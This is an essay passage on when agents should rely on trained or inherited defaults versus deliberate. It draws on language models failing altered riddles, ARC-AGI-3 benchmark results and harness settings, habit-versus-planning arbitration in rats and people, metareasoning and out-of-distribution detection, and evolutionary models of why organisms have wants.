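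In an old riddle, a car crash kills a man and injures his son. The surgeon says, "I can't operate, this boy is my son," because she is the boy's mother. Suppose someone rewrites the riddle so that the mother dies and the text states that the surgeon is the boy's father. If a language model still answers "his mother", it has given the answer to the old riddle.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered puzzles, often because they confidently repeated a solution that no longer worked.

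*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed puzzles to make them trivial. Even models that write out their reasoning before answering gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often returned only a final answer, but when that answer was wrong, it usually matched the original puzzle's solution. All the models did better when the same easy problems had a different setting and wording. They could therefore do the reasoning, but the familiar wording led them to the wrong answer.

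Longer reasoning can even lead to worse answers. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) altered the Fibonacci puzzle, about how many rabbits descend from one pair, by making the pair permanently infertile. A model that answered without first writing out its reasoning correctly concluded that the number of rabbits never changes. The reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and produced the usual growing series. This single example shows only that a model can use extra computation to defend a default.

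More recent models have the same problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared genuine riddles with questions that have the form of a riddle but no trick, so the literal answer is correct. Nine models looked for a hidden meaning in 82.7% of trials with genuine riddles and in 49.7% of trials without a trick, where the ideal figure is zero. The models distinguished the two kinds of question to some extent, but the riddle form still often misled them. *The Riddle Riddle* notes that the genuine riddles were probably in the training data, so a model could have answered them from memory.

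A model that ignores a change to a familiar puzzle may sometimes be right to do so. Suppose that 2% of people who copy a famous puzzle into a prompt change its meaning by accident, and 0.5% change it on purpose. A model that always assumed an accident and gave the familiar answer would be right on 80% of the changed puzzles, but it would fail every test built from deliberate changes. It would do better still to mention the discrepancy. The learner trained on nearly fair coins was slow to change its estimate for the same reason, since its training had made an accident the more likely explanation.

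The defence is weaker for the rabbit puzzle, because "permanently infertile" is unlikely to be a mistake. Test designers must also ensure that an altered puzzle has only one reasonable answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* added instructions, such as asking for the simplest valid solution, because some of its altered puzzles had several reasonable answers.

Test design also matters for *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which asked reasoning models to write out every move of a puzzle's solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One model almost always solved the puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves. Models began to fail with eight discs, which take 255 moves, and giving them the solution method hardly helped.

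Small error rates also matter more in longer solutions. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 31 moves without a mistake 97% of the time, but 255 moves only 77% of the time. In another puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Critics pointed out that some of the larger versions had no solution, since six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three.

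Neither objection explains why the model that could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 moves. The model may have been more familiar with the Tower of Hanoi, since it is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and the model has probably seen its solution many times, while the river puzzle with three pairs is rarer. This would be typical of a trained default, whose performance follows the training data more closely than the difficulty of the problem.

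### Games without instructions

A changed puzzle tests whether a network can put aside an answer it has learned. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test from the ARC Prize Foundation for which there should be no learned answer. It has 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal.

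To keep the games unfamiliar, the designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols and relied only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To test whether two games were too similar, they checked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

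The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

(human actions / model actions)²,

with a cap for models that are much more efficient than people. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total. A model that completed only the first level of every game, with 3.7 times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.5%.

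The best model scored at that level when the test came out in March 2026. After the scores were revised in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.50%, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI had between 0.10% and 0.40%. A few months before the test came out, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) had reported that a much simpler program did far better than language models on preview games. The program recorded the game states it had visited and searched systematically for new ones, using visual cues to decide what to try first.

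Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists most of these figures:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
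| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember. GPT-6's score on the list is 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter harness, so the October and November scores are probably comparable with the 99.9% and not with the 62.7%.

### Keeping the results of earlier thinking

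Computation matters less if its results are lost, as the difference between the two harnesses shows. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. In long games, it could also no longer see its oldest moves.

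OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and received a summary of the earlier part of a long game. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out harnesses built for the test and wanted companies to report their settings and costs clearly.

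ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes the comparison at six levels of reasoning effort on the 55 private games the organization uses to test commercial models. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
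|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning generally led to a higher score, although no reasoning did better than a little. The maximum setting was also the cheapest, presumably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. (Even at "none", the model still writes replies that it can read later, so it isn't playing purely by reflex.)

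Deliberating about unfamiliar cases is still expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Does the rise show that trained systems can handle novelty?

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that a reasoning model works well only in fields that its training covers and where it can get exact feedback on its answers, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. It also describes machines that adapt very efficiently and make fundamental innovations as "still well outside our reach".

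Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Better harnesses can't explain the whole rise, because Astra also reached 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes. So a trained network can work out the rules of a game it hasn't seen before.

A weaker form of the sceptical view is harder to dismiss. A company could generate millions of similar games, have a model solve them, and train on the successful solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, on purpose or not, with two earlier tests that used static puzzles. In its reasoning on one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct mapping from numbers to colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned one.

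If the same happened here, the private games would be new to the model but would belong to a familiar family. Meta-learning is supposed to work this way, and a wider mixture of coins fixed the stubborn learner in the same way. The model would still have to learn each game from scratch, so its success would be real, but it would tell us little about games of a very different kind. We can't tell from a score whether the model has this ability or a more general one. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't call it general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

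People also rely on earlier processes when they play these games, which gave them expectations about objects and gravity. The designers kept a game only if at least two of ten testers completed it, so the games suit human defaults. The claim that people can solve 100% of them means that at least some people can solve each game. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

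Many trained systems still fail on unfamiliar problems, and skill at one kind evidently doesn't guarantee skill at another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of static puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 had a similar gap in July, scoring 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out new problems that look familiar, which caused trouble in Go and in the altered riddles. Its games look new from the first frame, so a model has no ready answer. The ring of stones and the rewritten surgeon riddle look ordinary, so a network may treat them as old problems even if it can reason well about new ones.

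## What sets off fresh deliberation

An agent that can reason well about new problems still needs some signal that its default doesn't fit the case at hand. The signal has to take little computation, since an agent that thought hard about every case to find out whether it needed to would save no effort. The signal, like the default, comes from natural selection, learning or training, so it may be out of date too.

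### What a warning signal is worth

In the invented example at the start, deliberating uses 10 units, and a default loses 2 units on familiar cases and 50 on unfamiliar ones. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, the default loses 6.8 units on average. The agent could also have a detector for unfamiliar cases that uses 0.5 units per case and raises an alarm in 80% of unfamiliar cases and 10% of familiar ones. The agent would deliberate after every alarm and otherwise apply the default.

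| Case | Share of all cases | Loss in such a case | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no alarm | 81% | 2 | 1.62 |
| Familiar, false alarm | 9% | 10 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar, alarm | 8% | 10 | 0.80 |
| Unfamiliar, no alarm | 2% | 50 | 1.00 |

The contributions add up to 4.32, and the detector itself raises the average to 4.82, which is better than the default alone (6.8) or constant deliberation (10). The missed cases are 2% of the total but cause about a fifth of the loss.

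If H is the share of unfamiliar cases that raise an alarm, F the share of familiar cases that do, and q the share of cases that are unfamiliar, the average loss is

0.5 + (1 − q)(2 + 8F) + q(50 − 40H).

The same detector can be worth having in one environment and useless in another:

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Default alone | Constant deliberation | Default with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
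| 10% | 6.8 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 16.4 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 60% | 30.8 | 10 | 12.4 |

The detector is the best choice when between about 4% and 44% of cases are unfamiliar. After an alarm, the agent should deliberate only if the chance that the case is unfamiliar exceeds 1/6, the same threshold as before. An alarm raises that chance to 47% when 10% of cases are unfamiliar, but to only 7.5% when 1% are, so in the second case the agent should ignore it. The agent should respond to alarms only when more than about 2.4% of cases are unfamiliar. A detector therefore also depends on an assumption about how often things change, which an agent inherits if it inherits the detector.

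### Comparing the uncertainty of habit and plan

Much of the research on such signals concerns the choice between habit, which relies on stored values, and planning, which works through the consequences of each action. Researchers call the process that settles which of them controls a decision arbitration. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain relies on whichever is more certain. In their model, each system estimates the value of an action and the variance of that estimate, which measures how far off it could be. The value that guides the choice is then

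Q = Q_plan if Var_plan < Var_habit, and Q_habit otherwise.

The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where a larger β makes it favour the best action more strongly.

The two variances change differently as experience accumulates. A planner can use each new experience to revise its estimates for the whole task at once, but each step it looks ahead adds some error. With a habit, information about a reward reaches the values of earlier actions only gradually, as with the rat that learned about the cheese, but looking up a stored value adds no error.

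A simplified version of the model quantifies these effects. Suppose that, before any trials, the chance of a reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After k rewarded trials in a row, the variance of the estimate is (k + 1) / ((k + 2)²(k + 3)). Suppose also that habits learn from only half as many trials as planning does, that each step of planning adds 0.003 to the variance, and that only the last 20 trials count because the world may have changed since the earlier ones. A rat must press a lever, two steps from the food, and then go to the food tray, one step from it.

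| Situation | Variance of the plan | Variance of the habit | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, after 10 trials | 0.0119 | 0.0153 | plan |
| Lever, after long training | 0.0079 | 0.0059 | habit |
| Food tray, after long training | 0.0049 | 0.0059 | plan |
| One of two levers with different rewards, after long training | 0.0119 | 0.0153 | plan |

In the last row, the rat divides its 20 recent trials between two levers, so it never has enough experience with either for the habit to take over. Daw and colleagues' full simulations gave the same pattern, which agrees with outcome-devaluation tests on rats. Heavily trained rats keep pressing a single lever for food they have come to dislike, but they pressed less when they could choose between two levers with different rewards. The evidence about the food tray is weaker, because the key experiment reached statistical significance only when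 the researchers pooled several groups.

The rule explains when planning should be more accurate, but not how an agent saves the effort of planning. To compare the two variances, the agent needs the planner's estimate, and by then it has done the planning. Daw and colleagues suggest that an agent could make the comparison at every step of its search, and fall back on stored values once looking further ahead isn't worth the time. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth limited planning* concludes that people do something like this, and use stored values directly in their plans. A chess player does the same when she calculates three moves ahead and judges the resulting position by how it looks.

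Brain studies support the division into two systems more clearly than they support any rule for choosing between them. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, go on planning after training that would normally produce a habit. Damage to certain frontal areas makes even briefly trained behaviour habitual. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, disrupted an area at the front of people's brains. Disrupting the right side shifted everyone towards habit, while disrupting the left impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes several proposed rules for choosing between the systems and says that much more work is needed.

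### Comparing the value of information with the time it takes

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a rule that an agent can apply before it plans. It uses only the stored values and how uncertain they are. Finding out the true value q of an action helps only if it would change the agent's choice, which can happen in two ways:

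- The action looks best, but q is lower than the stored value of the second-best action. The agent gains the difference by switching.
- The action doesn't look best, but q is higher than the stored value of the one that does. The agent again gains the difference.

In every other case the gain is zero. The value of perfect information, VPI, is the average gain over all the values that q might have, weighted by their probabilities. The agent plans if

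VPI > R × τ,

where R is the average reward it has been earning per second and τ is the time that planning takes. The right-hand side is the reward that the agent gives up while it thinks.

Suppose that planning takes a rat two seconds, and that it has been earning 0.1 units per second, so planning has to gain more than 0.2. It is considering a left turn, whose stored value is 10, and its uncertainty about that value follows a bell curve:

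| Situation | Standard deviation | Value of the right turn | VPI of the left turn | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 4 | 6 | 0.33 | plan |
| After long training | 1 | 6 | 0.000007 | habit |
| After long training, equal rewards | 1 | 10 | 0.40 | plan |

The last row gives another explanation of why rats with two levers keep planning. The two rewards, food pellets and a sugar solution, were about equally attractive, so a small error in the stored values could change which lever seemed better. Unequal rewards could distinguish the two theories. If one lever's reward were much better, Keramati and colleagues' rule would eventually switch to habit, whereas Daw and colleagues' rule doesn't depend on the difference in value.

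Keramati and colleagues also use their rule to explain how long animals and people take to respond. Rats in a maze pause at a junction and turn their heads from one path to the other, and they do this less after long practice. In an experiment where people had to learn which symbols called for a response, they reacted slowly while working out the rule, faster once they had it, and slowly again after the experimenters reversed it. The movement itself took the same time throughout, which suggests the delay came from thinking. The model also predicts that response time grows in direct proportion to the number of options, but when people are new to a task, it grows with the logarithm of that number.

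The rule assumes that calculating VPI takes far less time than planning, which is reasonable because a formula gives the result directly. It also assumes that planning always gives the right answer, which is doubtful, as Keramati and colleagues acknowledge for tasks whose rules have just changed. *When to choose* reports that people often deliberate for longer than theories like this one recommend, and suggests that they value gaining information as well as the immediate reward.

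### When two responses disagree

An agent can also notice that it is inclined to do two incompatible things. If someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, the habit of reading produces "red", but the correct answer is "blue". Psychologists call the detection of such clashes conflict monitoring. A simple measure of conflict multiplies the strengths of the two responses, so strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 give a conflict of 0.72, while strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09.

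Conflict is different from uncertainty. If both responses have a strength of 0.1, the agent has little idea what to do, but the conflict is only 0.01. And if a single wrong answer comes to mind with a strength of 1, there is no conflict.

The bat-and-ball puzzle is a good test of whether people sense the risk of error in an answer that comes to mind easily. Researchers compare it with versions in which the quick answer is right. For example, if the bat costs $1.00 instead of $1.00 more than the ball, simple subtraction works. Thorstad collects the results for this and similar puzzles. When the quick answer is wrong, people take longer to answer and to judge their confidence, feel less sure they are right, and report stronger feelings of error. Studies that track their gaze or ask them to think aloud also suggest that they notice a conflict.

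None of these measures is decisive on its own. "$1.00 more than the ball" takes more effort to read than "$1.00", which could explain a slower response, but it is less clear why it would make people feel they had made a mistake. The size of the signal also matters, since many people who sense something wrong still answer ten cents. A study that Thorstad cites attributes the differences between people to how well they monitor their own thinking, how able they are to work out the answer, and how strong a warning they need before they override their first answer. The last of these is a threshold like the one in the detector example. Changing the numbers in the puzzle makes the mistake much less common, so a policy of usually trusting quick answers may lose little overall.

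If people sense a conflict before they have worked out the right answer, something must be competing with ten cents. They may have a second, weaker intuition, such as a sense that "more than" calls for a comparison, and a clash between the two intuitions may set off deliberation. This explanation is disputed, because psychologists disagree about the order in which quick and careful reasoning occur in these puzzles. It would solve part of the problem, because comparing intuitions takes little effort. But people need enough practice with comparisons to have the second intuition, so the signal would be weakest in those who had never learned the principle that the puzzle depends on.

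### How much time to spend on deciding how to think

After a warning, the agent still has to decide how long to think. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the total time into three parts:

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm

Here t_e is the time spent solving the problem, t_m is the time spent planning how to solve it, and t_mm is the time spent working out how to divide time between solving and planning.

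They begin with an agent that can only decide when to stop. Its answer is worth 1 − e^(−k·t_e) after t_e seconds, so it improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Each second of delay loses c. The agent should stop when another moment of thought would gain only as much as it loses, which is at

t_e = ln(k/c) / k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds, and the result is worth 0.23 after subtracting the loss from delay. If the situation is twice as urgent (c = 0.08), it should think for only 2.23 seconds, and the result is worth 0.02. If c is 0.1 or more, it should act at once.

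Planning how to solve a problem can shorten the total time needed. Suppose each second of planning raises the solving rate k by 0.05, and the agent needs an answer 90% as good as the best one. Without planning, this takes 23.0 seconds. By Horvitz and Breese's method, the agent should plan for 4.8 seconds and solve for 6.8, a total of 11.6, so planning takes about 40% of the time. If each second of planning raised k by less than about 0.004, the agent should not plan at all.

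The third part, t_mm, could have started the regress again, because working out how to divide time well itself takes time. In Horvitz and Breese's example, it is a constant 0.01 seconds. It can be this short because they derived the formula in advance, so the agent only has to insert a few numbers instead of deliberating at higher levels.

The agent must know those numbers, however, and it probably doesn't when the problem is unfamiliar. Suppose the agent expects k to be 0.1, but the problem is harder and k is really 0.02. With c = 0.04, it thinks for 9.16 seconds as before and ends up with about −0.20, whereas acting at once would have given it roughly 0. Horvitz and Breese mention replacing a single number with a probability distribution, but this helps only if the distribution allows for such problems.

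### Unfamiliar inputs and asking for help

Engineers have tried several ways for a trained network to detect, with little extra computation, inputs unlike its training data. The simplest uses the network's own confidence. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs gives each label a probability, and a program can raise an alarm if the higher one is below, say, 70%. But a photograph of a toaster may not set off the alarm, because the network has only those two labels and was never trained to divide its probability evenly between them when neither fits.

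A second method trains several networks from different random starting points and raises an alarm when they disagree. They should agree on inputs where the training data determined the answer, and often differ on others. This takes several times as much computation as using one network, and networks trained on the same data may still share a mistake.

A third method trains a separate network to estimate how probable an input is, and flags improbable inputs. This can fail badly. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks of this kind, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on.

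An agent that does notice an unfamiliar case need not deliberate about it alone. Thinking may rely on the same mistaken assumptions as the default, as when a reasoning model insisted that the infertile rabbits would breed. Suppose that deliberating still loses 10 on familiar cases but loses 40 on unfamiliar ones, because it often reaches a wrong answer. The agent can instead ask a reliable expert, which uses 20 units of the expert's time. If p is the probability that the case is unfamiliar, the average losses are

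- 2 + 48p for the default
- 10 + 30p for deliberating alone
- 20 for asking

The default is best up to p = 0.375 and asking is best above that, so deliberating alone is never the best option. With the original figures, where deliberation always works and uses 10 units, the agent should never ask. So whether to ask for help depends on how well the agent's own thinking works on unfamiliar cases, which is harder to judge than whether a case is unfamiliar.

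### Models that learn how long to think

Instead of attaching a detector, designers can train a language model to judge for itself when to reason. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, adapted the value of computation for this purpose. They score a piece of written reasoning z, for a question x with correct answer y, as

log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ × length of z.

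The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the right answer, and the third is a penalty for length. In an invented example, 100 tokens of reasoning raise that probability from 20% to 80% on a hard question and from 90% to 95% on an easy one. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, the hard question scores 1.39 − 0.50 = 0.89, and the easy one scores 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45.

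De Sabbata and colleagues had a model write four pieces of reasoning for each question and kept those that scored above the average for that question. They then trained the model on the ones they had kept, and repeated this for five rounds. The training set had 4,096 questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any reasoning that leads to a correct answer. These are the results for two of Meta's Llama models, with accuracy on a rescaled measure:

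| Model and method | Accuracy, familiar kinds of question | Tokens | Accuracy, unfamiliar test | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 27.0% | 151 |
| 3 billion parameters, length penalty | 50.1% | 171 | 29.5% | 96 |
| 8 billion parameters, STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 40.2% | 154 |
| 8 billion parameters, length penalty | 63.5% | 146 | 36.4% | 111 |

On familiar kinds of question, the penalty cut token use by 23% to 32% with no loss of accuracy. To check whether the models had learned to think selectively or only to think less, De Sabbata and colleagues counted a question as easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model wrote 145 tokens on hard questions and 72 on easy ones, which is 50% fewer, while the same model trained with STaR wrote 34% fewer on easy questions. For the larger model, the difference was 36% under both methods.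 So the larger model learned to write less on everything, without becoming any more selective than under STaR.

The unfamiliar test was a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields that the models had not trained on. The savings were again large, at 28% to 36%. The larger model's accuracy fell by nearly four points, but this could be chance because the margins of error overlap. Every model wrote less on this test than on the familiar questions and got far fewer answers right. The models may have failed to detect that the questions were beyond their ability. Writing less could also be sensible, because many of these questions test facts, and reasoning helps little when a model lacks the fact. The savings were indeed smaller in subjects such as physics and engineering, which need several steps.

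This early experiment used small models. De Sabbata and colleagues also describe later work that adds a length penalty to the training of reasoning models, and systems that let the user control how long a model reasons. Another approach is a router, a separate program that sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. OpenAI built one into ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, to choose between a quick model and one that reasons at length. The router failed for part of the first day, so many questions didn't reach the reasoning model, though it was still available. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the failure had made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

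Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, argue that most language-model systems that check their own answers start checking too late, after they have already written an answer. They cite a finding that models which commit early to a poor approach lose almost 20% in accuracy and seldom recover. They propose an extra stage before the first answer, in which the system judges how hard the problem is and chooses a strategy. They have not tested the proposal, and the added stage would have to learn to recognize difficulty from some set of problems, so it is again unclear how it would handle problems of another kind.

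### When the signal fails together with the default

The detector calculation used an average hit rate of 80%, but an average doesn't show which cases the detector misses. Suppose that half of the unfamiliar cases look odd and half look ordinary, and that the detector catches 95% of the odd-looking ones and only 10% of the ordinary-looking ones. Someone who tested it only on odd-looking cases would expect an average loss of 4.2 units, but the actual average would be 5.9. If all the unfamiliar cases look ordinary, the hit rate is no higher than the false alarm rate, and the average loss is 7.6, which is worse than having no detector.

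The risk is greatest when the signal and the default rely on the same information. In Keramati and colleagues' simulations, an agent trained for 240 trials kept pressing the lever after its food had become worthless. The stored values still favoured the lever by a wide margin and with little uncertainty, so the value of perfect information stayed low. An agent trained for 40 trials changed its behaviour immediately because it was still planning. The heavily trained agent started planning again later, but only because no food arrived during the test, which lowered its average reward and gradually reduced the difference between the stored values. Keramati and colleagues note the same weakness for verbal instructions. Telling a person that the food is now poisonous changes what the person knows but not the stored values that determine whether to deliberate.

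KataGo has a similar weakness, because its search relies on the network that misjudges the ring of stones. By contrast, an unexpected result gives the agent information that its default lacked. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* applies a model of arbitration to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which control goes to either habit or planning, whichever has predicted more reliably. Critical social learners, who think for themselves once a copied act has failed, use the same kind of signal. But the signal comes only after a mistake, and quolls seldom survive biting a large toad.

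People may also stop planning just when a situation becomes difficult. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* found that people planned more as a task became more complex, but fell back on habit when both complexity and uncertainty were high. This could be a failure of the signal to deliberate, or it could be reasonable, since a long plan based on a poor understanding may be no better than a habit.

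An agent can guard against a detector that misses unfamiliar cases by deliberating on a few cases chosen at random. In the example with 10% unfamiliar cases, deliberating on one case in twenty instead of applying the default adds only 0.05 × (10 − 6.8) = 0.16 units to the average loss. After 1,000 cases the agent has made about 50 checks, and the chance that at least one fell on an unfamiliar case is 99.5%. The agent can then discover the problem by comparing its answer with the default's, even if the case looked ordinary. In a stable environment, where the default is always right, the same checks add 0.4 units to the average loss. Random checks don't need a good warning signal, but they do need deliberation that gets the answer right, so they won't help an agent that reasons from the same false assumption as its default.

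## Whose goals the inherited way of deciding serves

An outer optimizer shapes an agent's defaults and the signals that make it stop and think. The optimizer keeps whatever scores well on its criterion, which for natural selection is the number of descendants. The agent may care about other things, so a policy for when to think can serve the agent poorly even if it is the best one by the optimizer's criterion.

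Take the invented default that loses 2 units per decision, compared with 10 for deliberating, and count both in descendants. Selection favours the default. Suppose that relying on it also leads to an illness in old age, and that the person counts this harm as 15 units per decision. By her own reckoning the default loses 17 units and deliberating loses 10, so she should think every time. She still inherits a mind that rarely does, because selection hardly responds to harm that comes after people have raised their children. (The mayflies' attraction to roads is a different problem, since it fails by selection's own criterion.)

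### Why people want more than descendants

Economists describe the relation between selection and the individual as a principal-agent problem, in which one party sets the incentives and another, who knows things the first doesn't, makes the choices. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, casts Nature as the principal and the individual as the agent, a metaphor for the outcomes selection tends to produce. Nature could prescribe every act, but this fails in situations that didn't arise during selection. It could instead give the agent wants and leave the agent to work out how to satisfy them.

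In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why evolution would not give an agent only a desire for descendants. They observe that people care about food for its own sake and readily give up expected offspring for other goods.

Robson's answer is that one life contains too little evidence. Suppose a parent wanted only surviving children and had to learn by experience which of two diets was better. She raises three children on each diet, and each child has a 60% chance of surviving on one and a 40% chance on the other. More children survive on the better diet only 54% of the time. The diets tie 28% of the time, and the worse one does better 18% of the time. By the time she has the result, she may be too old to use it. An inherited liking for the better food draws on the experience of many ancestors, and she has it from her first meal.

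Robson compares such likings to the scores that a chess program like Deep Blue gives to pieces. The program can examine every sequence of play only a few moves ahead, so it judges the resulting positions by the remaining pieces and a summary of how they are placed. A high score for the queen usually helps the program win, but it can also make the program keep the queen when giving it up would win the game.

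### A want for food, worked through

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, work out how strong such a want should be. Their agent can eat some food or refuse it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and its probability is p after eating and q after refusing. The agent sees only imperfect signs of p and q, and it has to interpret both by the same rule. Success is worth 1 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and eating is worth y in itself. It therefore eats whenever

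y + (estimate of p) > (estimate of q).

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's sign of it is a random number between 0 and 1, which the agent takes at face value. Let d be the estimate of p minus the estimate of q. Among all the cases with the same d, the true advantage of eating averages

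1/6 + d/2.

An agent with no want for food is undecided when d is 0, although eating would then raise its chance of success by 1/6 on average. It ought to be undecided where the true advantage is zero, which is at d = −1/3. A want of y = 1/3 moves it there. These are the resulting chances of success, which follow from the set-up by arithmetic:

| Agent | Want for food (y) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
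| Misjudges q | 0 | 50.0% |
| Misjudges q | 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Misjudges q | 1 (always eats) | 50.0% |
| Knows that q is 1/3 | 0 | 55.6% |
| Knows that q is 1/3 | 1/3 | 50.0% |

An inherited want for something other than descendants can correct an error in how an agent understands the world, so it helps only an agent that makes the error. Samuelson and Swinkels prove more generally that an agent that fully understood the world would have more descendants if descendants were all it wanted.

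The last row matters most for the question of whose goals a default serves. An agent that knows q and also has the want eats every time, because always eating is worth 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83 on its own scale. Eating only when p is above 1/3, which would be best for its descendants, is worth 0.56 + 0.22 = 0.78. The agent knows exactly how much reproductive success it is giving up, and given what it wants, it is right to eat every time.

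Selection could avoid all this by giving the agent accurate knowledge instead of a want, but Samuelson and Swinkels think that is far harder. If some individuals like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the reason. To build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects, selection would have to search a vastly larger set of possibilities. Adjusting the strength of one liking in small steps is an easy search, which also weakens the worry of Rich and colleagues that finding a good mind is intractable, at least for this part of the mind.

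### How far thinking may overrule a want

Selection also settles how much the agent's own judgement counts. If the true advantage of an act averages a + b·d, where b measures how informative the agent's estimate d is, the best want for that act is a/b. With a = 0.2, an agent with reliable estimates (b = 1) needs a want of 0.2, while one with nearly worthless estimates (b = 0.1) needs a want of 2. Success is worth only 1, so no belief could stop the second agent. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking and coughing as examples. People can hold off for a while, but not for long, whatever their reasons, presumably because our ancestors hardly ever had a good reason to.

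The same want often needs different strengths in different situations. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt, so his want for meat should be weak enough to let him stay home. He knows much less about whether a famine is coming, so when a steak is in front of him, the want should be strong enough to override his belief that he can do without it. Suppose the best strengths are 0.1 for the hunt and 0.4 for the steak. Selection can produce both with a want of 0.1 for eating meat and a discontent of 0.3 that he feels only when he leaves a visible steak uneaten.

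A modern diner with this design who resists the steak ends up 0.3 worse off than if he had never entered the restaurant. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this conflict is neither an evolutionary mistake nor simply a mismatch with modern life. The discontent improved their ancestral agent's choices, but the agent had to bear it.

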